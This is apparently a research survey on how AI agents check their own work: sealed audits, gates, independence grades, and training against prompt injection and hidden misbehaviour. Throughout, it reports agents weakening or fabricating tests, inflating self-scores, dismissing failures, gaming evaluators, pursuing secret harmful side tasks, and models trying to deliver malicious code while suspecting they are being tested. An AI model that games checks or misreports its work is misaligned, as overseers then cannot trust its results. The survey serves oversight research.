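Newer Claude models behaved better in a larger set of simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

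One possible remedy is to ask the agent directly, as part of its loop, whether its action is harmful, and stop it if it says yes. *SEAM* (2026) studied agents that operate ordinary software through its screens. The agents read a fact about a person that made an action harmful, then had to decide whether to confirm the action. Agents that didn't reason at length first never mentioned the fact before confirming in 98.8% of the harmful runs. When asked directly, the same agents said they should stop on 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks, but also on 38% to 44% of nearly identical harmless ones. Enforcing those answers would prevent many harmful actions but also halt about two in five harmless tasks.

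## What happens when an agent writes the tests it must pass?

An agent that can edit both its work and its tests can pass by improving the work or by changing the tests. It may change the tests even without an attacker or any intention to cheat. Suppose the billing agent's patch fails a test for customers who signed up on 29 February. The agent could loosen the test to accept any charge within ten dollars of the right one, or narrow it to check only customers who signed up in March. It could also write a test that expects the same wrong charge that the patch produces, which is a common-cause failure. A reviewer who reads the changes may notice a loosened limit or a missing case, but a test with the wrong expected charge looks just as strict as a correct one.

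Agents don't seem to routinely remove tests in ordinary projects. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared agent-supported and human-written changes, using 114,134 changes that 391 Java projects had accepted. Among changes of the same size, the odds of adding tests were about 1.5 times as high for agent-supported changes, while the odds of modifying or deleting tests were lower. The comparison leaves out any change that a reviewer rejected for weakening the tests. Extra tests are also useful only if they check for the right results.

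### Tests that repeat the mistake

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, asked five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to write tests for faulty programs that language models had produced. They chose faults that were fairly hard to expose. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty program, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation where it saw only the task description.

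Merely seeing the faulty program did similar damage. In new conversations, adding the program to the task description lowered detection by 13.2 percentage points on average. Removing the description as well lowered it by only another 1.9 points, so the models were mostly testing what the program did rather than what the task required. Asking them to reason first or to verify their tests did not close the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when it verified them as when it worked from the description alone, yet it detected fewer faults. Many of the unsuccessful tests reached the faulty behaviour but checked for the wrong answer.

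*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when models saw faulty code, 3.84% of the tests they wrote passed on the faulty version and failed on the corrected one, while 2.98% did the reverse. A test of the first kind is worse than no test because it rejects the correct repair.

Using a project's existing tests helps somewhat. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at the first passing self-test in 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B. When the agent had run the file or module the hidden tests belonged to, its patch passed them 72% of the time. When it had run only a script of its own, its patch passed 60% of the time, but there were only about 45 such runs.

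An agent can also dismiss a test failure without changing the test. In the FeatureArc study of evolving software features, Wang and colleagues found 367 stages that ended on a failing self-test. In 321 of them, the agent blamed the failure on something unrelated or on an older fault, but it had run the same test on the starting code to confirm this in only 23 of those. Some of these explanations were probably right, since 45.2% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests.

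### Ten rounds of rewriting programs and tests

Errors in self-written tests matter more when an agent uses the tests to decide which version of its work to keep. Guo, Cao and colleagues studied this in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), using programs that play five Atari video games. Each run began with a weak program and a set of tests. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the current code, the visible feedback and the test results, then rewrote the program and the tests. The tests returned a self-score between 0 and 1.

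A separate evaluation measured real performance, and the model never saw its results. It consisted of 30 complete games under altered conditions. For example, the game sometimes repeated the previous move. The table gives the final game scores of the seven models' programs. The last column shows the range of each model's self-scores across the five games.

| Player | Breakout | Pong | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | Self-scores |
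|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.7 | −20.7 | 148 | 68 | 307 | none |
| Human | 30.5 | 14.6 | 1,669 | 42,055 | 6,952 | none |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | −21.0 | 310 | 110 | 204 | 0.71 to 0.97 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | −16.2 | 282 | 71 | 1,572 | 0.70 to 0.91 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | −21.0 | 137 | 0 | 364 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | −21.0 | 70 | 80 | 345 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.0 | −21.0 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
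| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | −21.0 | 270 | 100 | 550 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | −21.0 | 272 | 0 | 879 | 1.00 on all five |

All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 scored below random play in the game itself. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score on every game, even though its programs lost every point in Pong and scored nothing in Seaquest.

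Of the 15 programs that did worse than random play, six were Pong programs that scored −21, the lowest possible score and only slightly below random play's −20.7. In the other four games, 9 of 28 programs did worse than random. The self-score can be the share of tests passed rather than a prediction of the game score, so a program can earn 1.00 on tests that measure little of what it takes to win. Because the hidden evaluation changed the playing conditions, part of the gap between the two scores may come from situations the models had no reason to test. The self-score is still a poor basis for deciding whether to release a program, since it was about as high for useless programs as for the best ones.

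Guo and colleagues distinguish two failures behind these numbers. An agent can fail to discover a good program, even though it already passes its tests, or fail to retain one by later overwriting it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached a score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the share of tests it passed stayed near 100%. Keeping the old version would have prevented that loss, but it can't help an agent that never found a good program.

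Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to damage strategies they have found, while stronger ones are more stable but misjudge the real playing conditions. Their figures only weakly support this. In a pilot with four models on Breakout, GPT-5.5 lost 9.5 points from a peak of 17.0, or more than half, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost about a third.

### Why stricter rules for the tests did not help

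In experiments on Breakout, Guo and colleagues tried to stop the agent from weakening its tests by allowing only edits that made the tests stricter. A second rule required the new program to beat a trivial baseline, which rules out tests that anything can pass. Under each rule, four of six models ended with a lower real score than with no rule, though some of the differences were tiny. Final self-scores stayed between 0.78 and 1.00.

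The program can get worse while still satisfying both rules. An agent can add demanding tests for situations that rarely arise in a real game, and a program that has lost most of its skill can still beat a trivial baseline. Neither rule requires the new program to play better than the current one under the conditions that matter.

#### A limit on any rule that uses only the agent's evidence

A cleverer rule might do better, but only if the evidence differs between harmless and harmful changes. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of everything the agent can see when a change does no harm, and $P_-$ the distribution when the change makes the work worse. The total variation distance $\text{TV}(P_+, P_-)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if the evidence is always enough to tell the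 cases apart.

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a rule rejects a good change (a false alarm), and $\beta$ the probability that it accepts a bad one. If the rule rejects whenever the evidence falls in some set $R$, then $\alpha = P_+(R)$ and $\beta = 1 - P_-(R)$. Adding them gives

$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - \big(P_-(R) - P_+(R)\big) \geq 1 - \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)$$

because the difference in brackets can't exceed the total variation distance. So if the evidence looks alike for good and bad changes, no rule that uses only this evidence can keep both error rates low.

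For example, suppose 95% of good changes and 90% of bad ones pass the agent's tests, and the agent has no other evidence. The distance is 0.05, so the two error rates must add up to at least 95%. Accepting every change that passes gives a false alarm rate of 5% but lets through 90% of the bad changes. Rejecting every change lets no bad ones through but gives a false alarm rate of 100%. Whatever rule the agent uses, at least one error rate will be 47.5% or more.

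The result is conditional, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. A good set of self-written tests could make the distance large, so the result doesn't show that an agent's own evidence is always uninformative. They did not estimate the distance for their game-playing agents, so the stricter rules may have failed because the evidence was poor or because the rules used it badly. The result also doesn't prove that an outside check will work, because the same inequality applies to outside evidence, which helps only if it looks different for good and bad changes. An attacker who can write what the agent sees can directly shrink the distance.

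### A sealed audit

To add evidence that the agent doesn't control, Guo and colleagues built the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). The agent keeps its own tests and can use them for debugging, but they no longer decide which program it keeps. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests, and the surrounding software checks that they are valid.
2. The software runs the agent's tests and records the self-score, which has no effect on the decision.
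3. It plays both the current program and the new one on a fixed set of hidden games. The agent's training, its tests and the final evaluation all use different games.
4. It accepts the new program unless its average audit score is clearly below that of the current one.
5. It tells the agent only "accept" or "reject". After a rejection, it restores both the current program and the current tests.

If $A$ is the average score on the hidden games, the software accepts the new program when

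$$A(\text{new}) \geq A(\text{current}) - \max\big(\delta_{\min},\ \rho\,|A(\text{current})|\big)$$

The last term is a tolerance for small differences, where $\delta_{\min}$ sets its minimum size and $\rho$ sets it as a share of the current score. Losses within this tolerance can add up. If $\rho$ were 10%, a program that scored 12.6 could replace one that scored 14, and a program that scored 11.3 could then replace that one. After ten such steps the score would be below 5, even though each step followed the rule.

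The audit is an external check, and it raised the average Breakout score of all six models:

| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Must beat a baseline | Own tests decide | Sealed audit | Audit with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
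| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

In the column "Own tests decide", the software also restored the current program and tests after a rejection, but the decision was based on the agent's own tests. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and some runs differed widely. The three Doubao runs under the sealed audit spanned 52 points, more than their average of 35.1.

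On three other games, the audit improved the score in 9 of 12 comparisons and slightly lowered it in one. The other two were Pong programs, which stayed at −21 because a rule for rejecting bad changes can't supply good ones. One of the nine gains is doubtful. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 801 on Ms. Pac-Man with the audit and 779 without it, but their earlier results give the score without the audit as 879.

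#### How much of the gain comes from the audit?

The Breakout table doesn't give every method the same number of attempts, so a method may have won because its agent could try more programs. In the four-model pilot, Guo and colleagues allowed the same number of candidate programs under each method:

| Method | Average best score | Average final score | Lost from best to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 14.6 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
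| Own tests decide, with rollback | 14.4 | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| Sealed audit, with rollback | 15.8 | 15.4 | 0.4 |

The agents found similarly good programs under all three methods, so the audit's main benefit was to stop them from overwriting those programs. But with rollback available, the agent's own tests prevented nearly as much of the loss. The sealed audit beat no protection by 7.7 points, and the agent's own tests recovered 6.2 of those. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they did marginally better than the audit. Either those tests carried some useful information, or accepting fewer changes was enough to limit the damage. The pilot is good evidence for keeping old versions but much weaker evidence that the audit must be external. The main table favours the external audit more strongly, but unlike the pilot, it does not hold the number of attempts equal.

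### When the agent can see the evaluator's scores

The last column of the main Breakout table covers runs in which the agent received the audit's numerical scores after a rejection. Five of the six models did worse than under the sealed audit, and one did the same. Most of the differences are small relative to the spread between runs, and five models still did better than with no protection. The agents weren't instructed to defeat the audit, so the experiment doesn't measure what a deliberate attacker could do with the scores.

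Some program-repair agents are designed to produce several candidate patches and consult an evaluator's score or written explanation when choosing among them. If a similar evaluator later ranks the agents, an agent may do well because it has learned to choose patches that evaluator scores highly. To study how this affects rankings, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AuditRepairBench*, ranked 60 repair systems with two versions of an evaluator, keeping the tasks and systems the same. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.74, so roughly 13% of pairs of systems changed order. The typical system moved by about three places.

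Hu and colleagues report seven changes among the top three and trace four of them to systems that used the evaluator's output during repair. One system read the evaluator's explanations, another had its verdict in the prompt, a third used its scores for the candidates and a fourth stored old scores in memory. (Two rankings can differ by at most six systems in their top threes, so the count of seven presumably covers several subsets of the tasks.)

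To test the connection, Hu and colleagues hid the evaluator's output from each system while it chose a patch, but left the final evaluation unchanged. With the output hidden, the four systems moved 3.2 to 4.5 fewer places when the evaluator changed, while the other three moved 0.6 to 1.1 fewer. The difference is this large partly because they counted a system as dependent on the evaluator only if hiding the output reduced its movement by more than three places.

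A separate set of repairs suggests that the problem is easy to fix once someone has found it. In six systems, Hu and colleagues blocked only the route through which the evaluator's output reached the choice of patch, using fewer than 50 lines of code per system. They report that this cut the movement in rank by 55% to 74%, while the share of tasks solved fell by less than one percentage point. In a seventh system they blocked every such route, which cut the movement by 44% and lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. The evaluator's output therefore seems both to help agents solve tasks and to make their rank depend on who is judging.

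A stable rank doesn't prove that patches are correct, and the study doesn't show that the four systems wrote worse code. The full analysis also requires access to a system's internals. Only 20 of the 60 systems were open enough for it, and commercial agents often aren't.

### When the audit is wrong

Hiding the scores can't correct an audit that measures the wrong thing. In a longer Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the sealed audit accepted a new program because it scored 14.2 on the audit, up from 12.7 for the old program. Its real score was 13.8, down from 17.6. The audit then rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0. Those rejections probably prevented some large losses, but each rollback kept the worse of the first two programs.

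An audit also becomes less trustworthy as the agent reuses it, even if it reveals only one bit each time. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) illustrates this problem with the sealed audit. Suppose the audit secretly contains one of 20 possible tasks, and the agent submits 20 programs in turn, each able to do a different task. The first program has a 5% chance of passing. If ten fail, the next has a 10% chance, and one of the 20 is certain to pass. The program that passes is no better than the others, since it does only one task in 20. A stranger who can keep submitting patches to the billing project's private tests could exploit the same weakness.

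Lu proposes drawing new cases for every decision and setting a limit on the total risk of error. For a 5% risk over ten decisions, each decision gets 0.5%. If the two programs' scores on each case can differ by anything from −1 to 1, the average improvement over $m$ new cases must exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/0.005)}{m}}$$

With 100 cases, the new program must appear better by at least 0.33, and accepting an improvement of 0.1 takes about 1,060 cases per decision. These figures account only for chance in which cases are sampled. If the audit's cases differ from real use, the threshold must also include an allowance for the mismatch, and the audit's own data can't determine its size. Lu gives the example of an audit that always reports the largest possible improvement when the change actually makes things worse. Without the allowance, more cases make the wrong decision look more certain.

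## Which checks survive manipulation, and what do they cost?

An audit that the agent cannot edit can still fail if an attacker can write the evidence it uses. Most remedies protect only one part of a check, and few researchers have tested their remedies against an adaptive attacker.

| Remedy | What it protects against | Tested against an adaptive attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code that traces reported numbers to their sources | Reports that don't match the evidence | No |
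| An auditor that is independent of the agent | Shared blind spots, pressure on the auditor, altered records | No, only modelled |
| A gate outside the agent's reach | Harmful changes to the agent's own instructions | No |
| Training in checking and repair | Ordinary mistakes | No |
| Training against prompt injection | Instructions planted in material the agent reads | Yes |
| Training to report misbehaviour | Harmful actions that the agent hides | Yes |

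### Checks done by ordinary code

Planted text may sway a model judge, but not a program that only compares two numbers. However, such a program checks only what its author wrote it to check. Dong measured both the benefit and the limitation in a study of reported scientific results.

Dong took 74 correct programs that each calculate a number or a short list of numbers, and packaged each with its inputs, a run log, a results file and a short report. Each report had to cite the file and quote the passage behind every number. Dong then made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 copies the files disagreed with one another, for example because Dong had swapped two digits in the report. In the other 25, the log, the results file and the report all contained the same wrong number.

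An ordinary program followed each citation and compared the numbers. It flagged all 49 inconsistent reports, none of the 25 consistent fabrications and none of the 74 clean packages. A model auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each package four times and flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications, 21 of them for a sound reason. It usually worked out the result from the code, and in one case got 1 where the report gave 1,000. It also flagged 12 of the clean packages. Eight of those flags exposed real mistakes that Dong had made in building the packages, and the other four were wrong.

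The two checks complement each other. The program compares the files with one another, so it detects disagreements exactly but misses an error that all the files repeat. The model can catch that error because it compares the reported number with what the code should produce, but it sometimes gets the calculation wrong.

The program caught 49 of the 74 faulty packages (66%), but it would catch nothing from an attacker who could write the log, the results and the report so that they agree. The model caught 23 of 25 fabrications, which isn't a detection rate under attack either, because nobody adjusted the fabrications to get past it.

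Dong closed most of this gap with a different program, which reran the code and compared its output with the report. It caught all but 4 of the 74 faults, and those four were changes to numbers near zero that fell within the comparison's tolerance. So the earlier program missed fabrication because it relied on the log, not because it was ordinary code. An attacker who can change the code or its inputs can still defeat the rerun by making the code produce the wrong number every time.

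Dong found a similar division of labour in 280 small tables of scientific data, half of which had a planted fault. A program written from the tables' documentation flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables, the model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The program caught every table with duplicated rows, while the model caught none. The model did better when the fault showed only in the relation between columns. Its explanation for one table was that three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres can't have an average radius of 1.6.

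In Dong's auditing system, a failed check run by ordinary code blocks the work regardless of the model's output, so an attacker can't overturn that result by manipulating the model. The system also rejects repairs to files outside the audit and alerts the auditor when a repair deletes an assertion or skips a test.

#### Proofs and fresh evidence

Ordinary code can also check a mathematical proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) applies this to solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula has a solution. A solver may contain errors, so when it reports that a formula has no solution it must also supply a proof, which a separate checker accepts or rejects. The checker has a proof of its own, which establishes that

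$$\text{accepted} \Longrightarrow \exists f:\ \text{parse}(b) = f \ \text{ and } f \text{ has no solution}$$

where $b$ is the input file. If the checker accepts, the file really does contain a formula with no solution, however the solver arrived at its proof. The guarantee extends to the step that turns the result into a verdict. If someone swaps or deletes one of the commands with which the checker exits, the altered checker no longer passes verification.

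An agent that writes proofs could cheat by proving an easier claim. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) guards against this by having humans write a contract for each function, which fixes the claim in advance. The agent writes only the proof, and a set of gates rejects any change that weakens the claim or adds unproven assumptions. The paper acknowledges that the gates stop only the kinds of cheating they were written to detect. A contract can also be wrong, in which case a valid proof would certify the wrong behaviour.

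Many tasks have no contract to prove anything against. For agents that operate ordinary software through its screens, *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a separate model that checks fresh screenshots. This verifier must find evidence that the agent made the requested change, because the agent could otherwise be credited with something that was already there. It must also confirm that protected fields still show the same values. The verifier doesn't share the agent's prompts or reasoning, which should make it less lenient towards the agent's work, but it can't detect changes that never appear on the screen.

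### Three grades of independence

Checks by a separate model or team vary in how independent they are, though they are often simply called independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade independence from 0 to 3 on three scales.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the audited agent | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent |
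| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | The operator or the provider, but not the agent |
| 2 | A separate organisation, paid by the company under audit | At most a cloud host | A provider that fabricates records before sealing them |
| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No model or other learned component | Someone who breaks the secure hardware |

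For grade 2 evidence, the system signs each record and an outside witness keeps a hash of the log, so later changes can be detected. For grade 3, the agent runs on secure hardware that certifies which code produced the record.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

$$g = \min(P, S, E)$$

where $P$ is the grade for control, $S$ for shared components and $E$ for evidence. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets an overall grade of 0 if it runs the agent's own model on the agent's own reports. The argument for this weakest-link rule is that an attacker can choose which scale to attack. Altered evidence can mislead even an auditor that nobody can pressure.

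Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the grades with an agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts. Suppose the company's internal audit team checks it with a second agent, which uses the same model family and reads the provider's logs. This check gets grades of 1, 0 and 1, for an overall grade of 0. Text planted in a supplier's note that misled the first agent would probably mislead the second as well, and an operator could rewrite the logs. An outside firm that uses another vendor's model, matches invoices with ordinary code and reads sealed records gets grades of 2, 3 and 3. The code is certain to catch a duplicate invoice, and any rewriting of the logs is detectable. The planted note could still go unnoticed, because catching it depends on a model's judgement.

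They also estimate the chance that an audit finds and reports a fault of type $f$ that the agent missed:

$$\text{chance} = d(P) \times c(S, f) \times [E \geq e(f)]$$

Here $d$ is the chance that the auditor reports what it finds, and $c$ is the chance that it finds the fault. The last factor is 1 if the evidence is good enough to reveal the fault and 0 if it isn't. With the values Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, the internal audit has a $0.6 \times 0.099$, or 5.9%, chance of finding and reporting a fault that ordinary logs can reveal, and no chance for other faults. The outside firm has at least a 77.3% chance for every type of fault they consider. They did not measure these inputs, so the results show only what follows from the assumptions.

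The formula doesn't fully support the weakest-link rule. An internal team with a different model and sealed records (grades 1, 3 and 3) has a worst-case chance of 51.6%, compared with 45.8% for an audit graded 2 on every scale. The rule ranks the second audit higher because it uses only the lowest grade, so a strength on one scale can't offset a weakness on another. Averaging the grades would be worse. Across all 64 combinations, the average overstated the worst-case protection in 92% of cases, while the minimum overstated it in 27%. The minimum is therefore a reasonable warning, but listing all three grades is more informative.

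Ordinary code contains no model, so it can reach grade 3 for shared components as long as it doesn't get its data through the agent's own connection. It can still share a mistaken specification with the agent. Evidence with a high grade can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the recording had stopped at exactly the tool's size limit. A signature on such a record proves that nobody altered it, but the record covers only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out.

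None of the three grades directly measures who can change the standard. If a stranger gets a bad test accepted, that test could lead an auditor to approve a wrong patch without lowering any of its grades.

### A gate outside the agent's reach

Some agents write instructions for their own future use, so a bad repair can affect every later task. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the agent proposes these instructions, but a separate software gate accepts or rejects them. As with the sealed audit of game-playing programs, the agent can't edit the gate, the evaluator or the stored test cases.

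When the evaluator detects a failure, the agent writes a rule meant to prevent it. The software then replays up to three earlier failures with the new rule in force, along with up to two protected cases, sessions in which something had worked. If $\Delta_j(s_i)$ is the change in score on measure $j$ in session $s_i$, and $\hat\jmath$ is the measure that the rule should improve, the gate keeps the rule when

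$$\Delta_{\hat\jmath}(s_i) \geq 0.05 \ \text{ for at least one failure } i, \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_j(s_i) > -0.05 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and } j$$

The rule must help with at least one of the failures without noticeably worsening any measure in any replayed session.

After replaying sessions, the gate accepted 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 had improved the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. A gate that tested only whether a rule fixed its target would have kept all 211. So about a third of the rules that fixed their target also did detectable damage elsewhere. The true share is probably higher, because two protected cases can reveal only some of the damage.

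This is good evidence that repairs need a test for side effects, but weaker evidence that the gate improves agents. Agents with the harness scored higher than those without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues also didn't test agents with the same rules but no gate, so the gains may come from the rules rather than the gate.

The gate's protection depended heavily on replays. On Terminal-Bench, replaying a session would have meant rebuilding the whole task, so the gate instead checked whether the failure recurred in the next three sessions, and it rejected no rules. Rules that pass individually can also do harm together. With GPT-5.6 Luna on a set of office and app tasks, the harness went from an advantage of 0.017 to a disadvantage of 0.016, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. A further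 check replayed stored failures under all the active rules, but it looked for drops of at least 0.05 in single cases and would have missed a small decline spread over many tasks.

Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent isn't trying to get around the gate. They don't defend against an agent that manipulates the evaluator or stores its changes somewhere else, or against a rule whose harm none of the measures capture. An outside attacker might exploit these gaps by planting text that leads a well-behaved agent to propose such a rule.

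### Training the agent itself

Training changes the model instead of the software around it. This can help when no external check exists, but the agent still produces the verdict.

#### Practice at checking and repair

Luo and colleagues tried to improve the weak self-checking they had measured in terminal agents. They had a small model produce a complete solution, then handed the task to a stronger model, GLM-5.2, which checked the solution, repaired any faults and checked again. They kept only the runs that ended with a correct solution and trained the small model to imitate GLM-5.2's checks and repairs.

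Practice on their own drafts raised the success rates of three Qwen3.5 models on TerminalBench 2.1 by 9.74, 16.85 and 11.61 percentage points. Training on complete runs by a stronger model raised them by only 1.12 to 8.61 points, and it lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified, a different set of coding tasks, by 6 to 26 points. Practice on their own drafts changed those scores by between −2.20 and +4.27 points. It probably works better because a model's own drafts contain the mistakes it will have to find.

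On average, the models gained 5.5 points from better first solutions and 7.2 from better checking and repair. Luo and colleagues did not test an attacker, so these gains don't show how well a checker works when it reads false evidence.

#### Practice at resisting planted instructions

In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to resist prompt injection. They planted instructions in the tool results of recorded tasks and sampled each small model's possible next actions, some of which followed the planted instructions. A stronger model then explained in writing the user's goal, the planted instruction, and why the right action was better than those the small model had proposed. The small models learned to write such explanations before acting.

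They tested the result with fixed attacks from AgentDojo and then with an adaptive attacker, a model trained separately against each target over 20 rounds.

| Model and defence | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed after the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 7.59% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.95% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-reflection training | 1.26% | 17.5% |
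| Qwen3-8B, no defence | 16.97% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-reflection training | 1.05% | 17.0% |

Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains a model to ignore instructions in outside material, did slightly better than self-reflection training against fixed attacks but far worse against the adaptive attacker. Anyone choosing between them by the fixed attacks alone would have picked the weaker defence. The two tests use different tasks, so only the rankings, not the rates, can be compared across columns.

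A 17% success rate is a large improvement but still too high for an agent that an attacker can approach repeatedly. The attacker's success rate was also higher in its best round than in its last, reaching 26.5% against the trained Llama model and 21.5% against Qwen, and a real attacker would keep the best version.

The comparison with the model's own bad actions seems essential. When Wang and colleagues left it out of the training but kept the rest of the explanation, adaptive attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 65.0% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence. The explanation also has to appear when the model is used. With it turned off, fixed attacks on the trained model succeeded 14.33% of the time. The training targets planted instructions, so there is little reason to expect it to help against a plain lie such as the false bug report.

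#### Practice at reporting misbehaviour

An agent may recognise that an action is harmful and take it anyway without telling anyone. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, published by OpenAI, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) tried to get agents to report such actions. They recorded agents that had secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task, then added a call to a reporting tool beside each step that served that task. They trained three older models, each on roughly 400 pairs of recordings, one with misbehaviour and one without.

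In 15 new environments, self-reporting cut the share of runs in which a harmful action succeeded undetected from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Self-reporting also carried over to situations in which nobody had told the agent to misbehave. A separate monitoring model missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that self-reporting caught, even with a 5% false alarm rate.

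Lee and colleagues then tested the defences against an adversary that knew how they worked and adjusted over repeated attempts. No single defence was fully robust, and the combination of self-reporting and a separate monitor did best. This fits the scales of Ghanem and Al-Bander, which rank an agent's own account as the weakest kind of evidence. A self-report also protects nobody unless the software stops the run when it receives it, and an agent can't report a mistake it doesn't know it has made.

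### What the protection costs

A check that flags nearly everything will catch most faults, but it will also stop a lot of good work. If a share $a$ of the work is correct, a check with detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$ blocks

$$\frac{a\,f}{(1-a)\,d}$$

correct items for every faulty one it catches. The table applies this to Dong's studies on the assumption that 10% of the work is faulty.

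| Check | Faulty items flagged | Correct items flagged | Correct items blocked per faulty item caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data tables, ordinary code | 65.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Data tables, code and model together | 80.0% | 2.9% | 0.3 |
| Scientific code, model reads once | 61.7% | 19.8% | 2.9 |
| Scientific code, model reads eight times | 72.8% | 36.0% | 4.5 |
| The same, with a misleading task description | 87.7% | 68.7% | 7.1 |

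If only 1% of the work were faulty, each figure in the last column would be eleven times as high. Eight readings would block 49 correct programs for every faulty one they caught. Some of these false alarms may come from flaws in the benchmark, because a later review found that its tests reject some correct programs and some of its specifications contradict themselves.

The last two rows differ only in how Dong described the task. Dong first gave the auditor the whole research problem, although each program was supposed to solve only one step, and the auditor flagged correct programs for omitting the rest. Naming the step cut false alarms by 33 percentage points and detection by 15. A pass multiplied the odds that a program was correct by about 2.5 before the change and 2.4 after, so the clearer description greatly reduced unnecessary blocking and left a pass almost as informative.

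Flagging more faults doesn't necessarily lead to more repairs. In Dong's study of short Python functions, the auditor got an extra one-sentence instruction to look for problems that the visible tests didn't cover. The number of faulty functions it flagged rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. But after one round of revision, the share of functions that passed the hidden tests had risen by only 5.4 percentage points, which could be chance.

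Defensive training can also make an agent worse at its ordinary work. After self-reflection training, Qwen3-8B's task completion rate without attacks fell from 60.8% to 51.6%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 27.8% to 37.1%. Lee and colleagues compared self-reporting with a simpler method that trains the agent to ignore malicious side tasks. With the simpler method, the agent also learned to ignore harmless system instructions, and its compliance with them fell from 97% to 4%. Self-reporting avoided this problem and produced almost no false reports.

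The Self-Healing Harness was the most expensive of the remedies with published running costs. Running the tasks cost \$211 with it and \$177 without it. Repairs cost another \$93, bringing the total to 1.72 times the cost without the harness. The runs also took 1.7 to 7 times as long, mostly because the agent had to wait for an evaluation after every turn.

The trained models were cheaper to run. Those trained by Luo and colleagues wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text as before training, but they needed fewer turns and so reread their earlier work less often. Their total token cost on tasks that all versions could solve fell by 0.3% to 22.4%. Self-reflection training shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by about 18%. These savings exclude the cost of training, which required thousands of recorded runs in both studies.

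External checks need maintenance too. While developing their harness, Tayebati and colleagues found that the evaluator was marking agents down for using the harness's tools. Of the explanations they sampled, 14% cited this as a fault, and new instructions to the evaluator reduced the share to 0.17%. They found the error by reading the evaluator's explanations, which takes some of the human attention that self-auditing agents were supposed to save.
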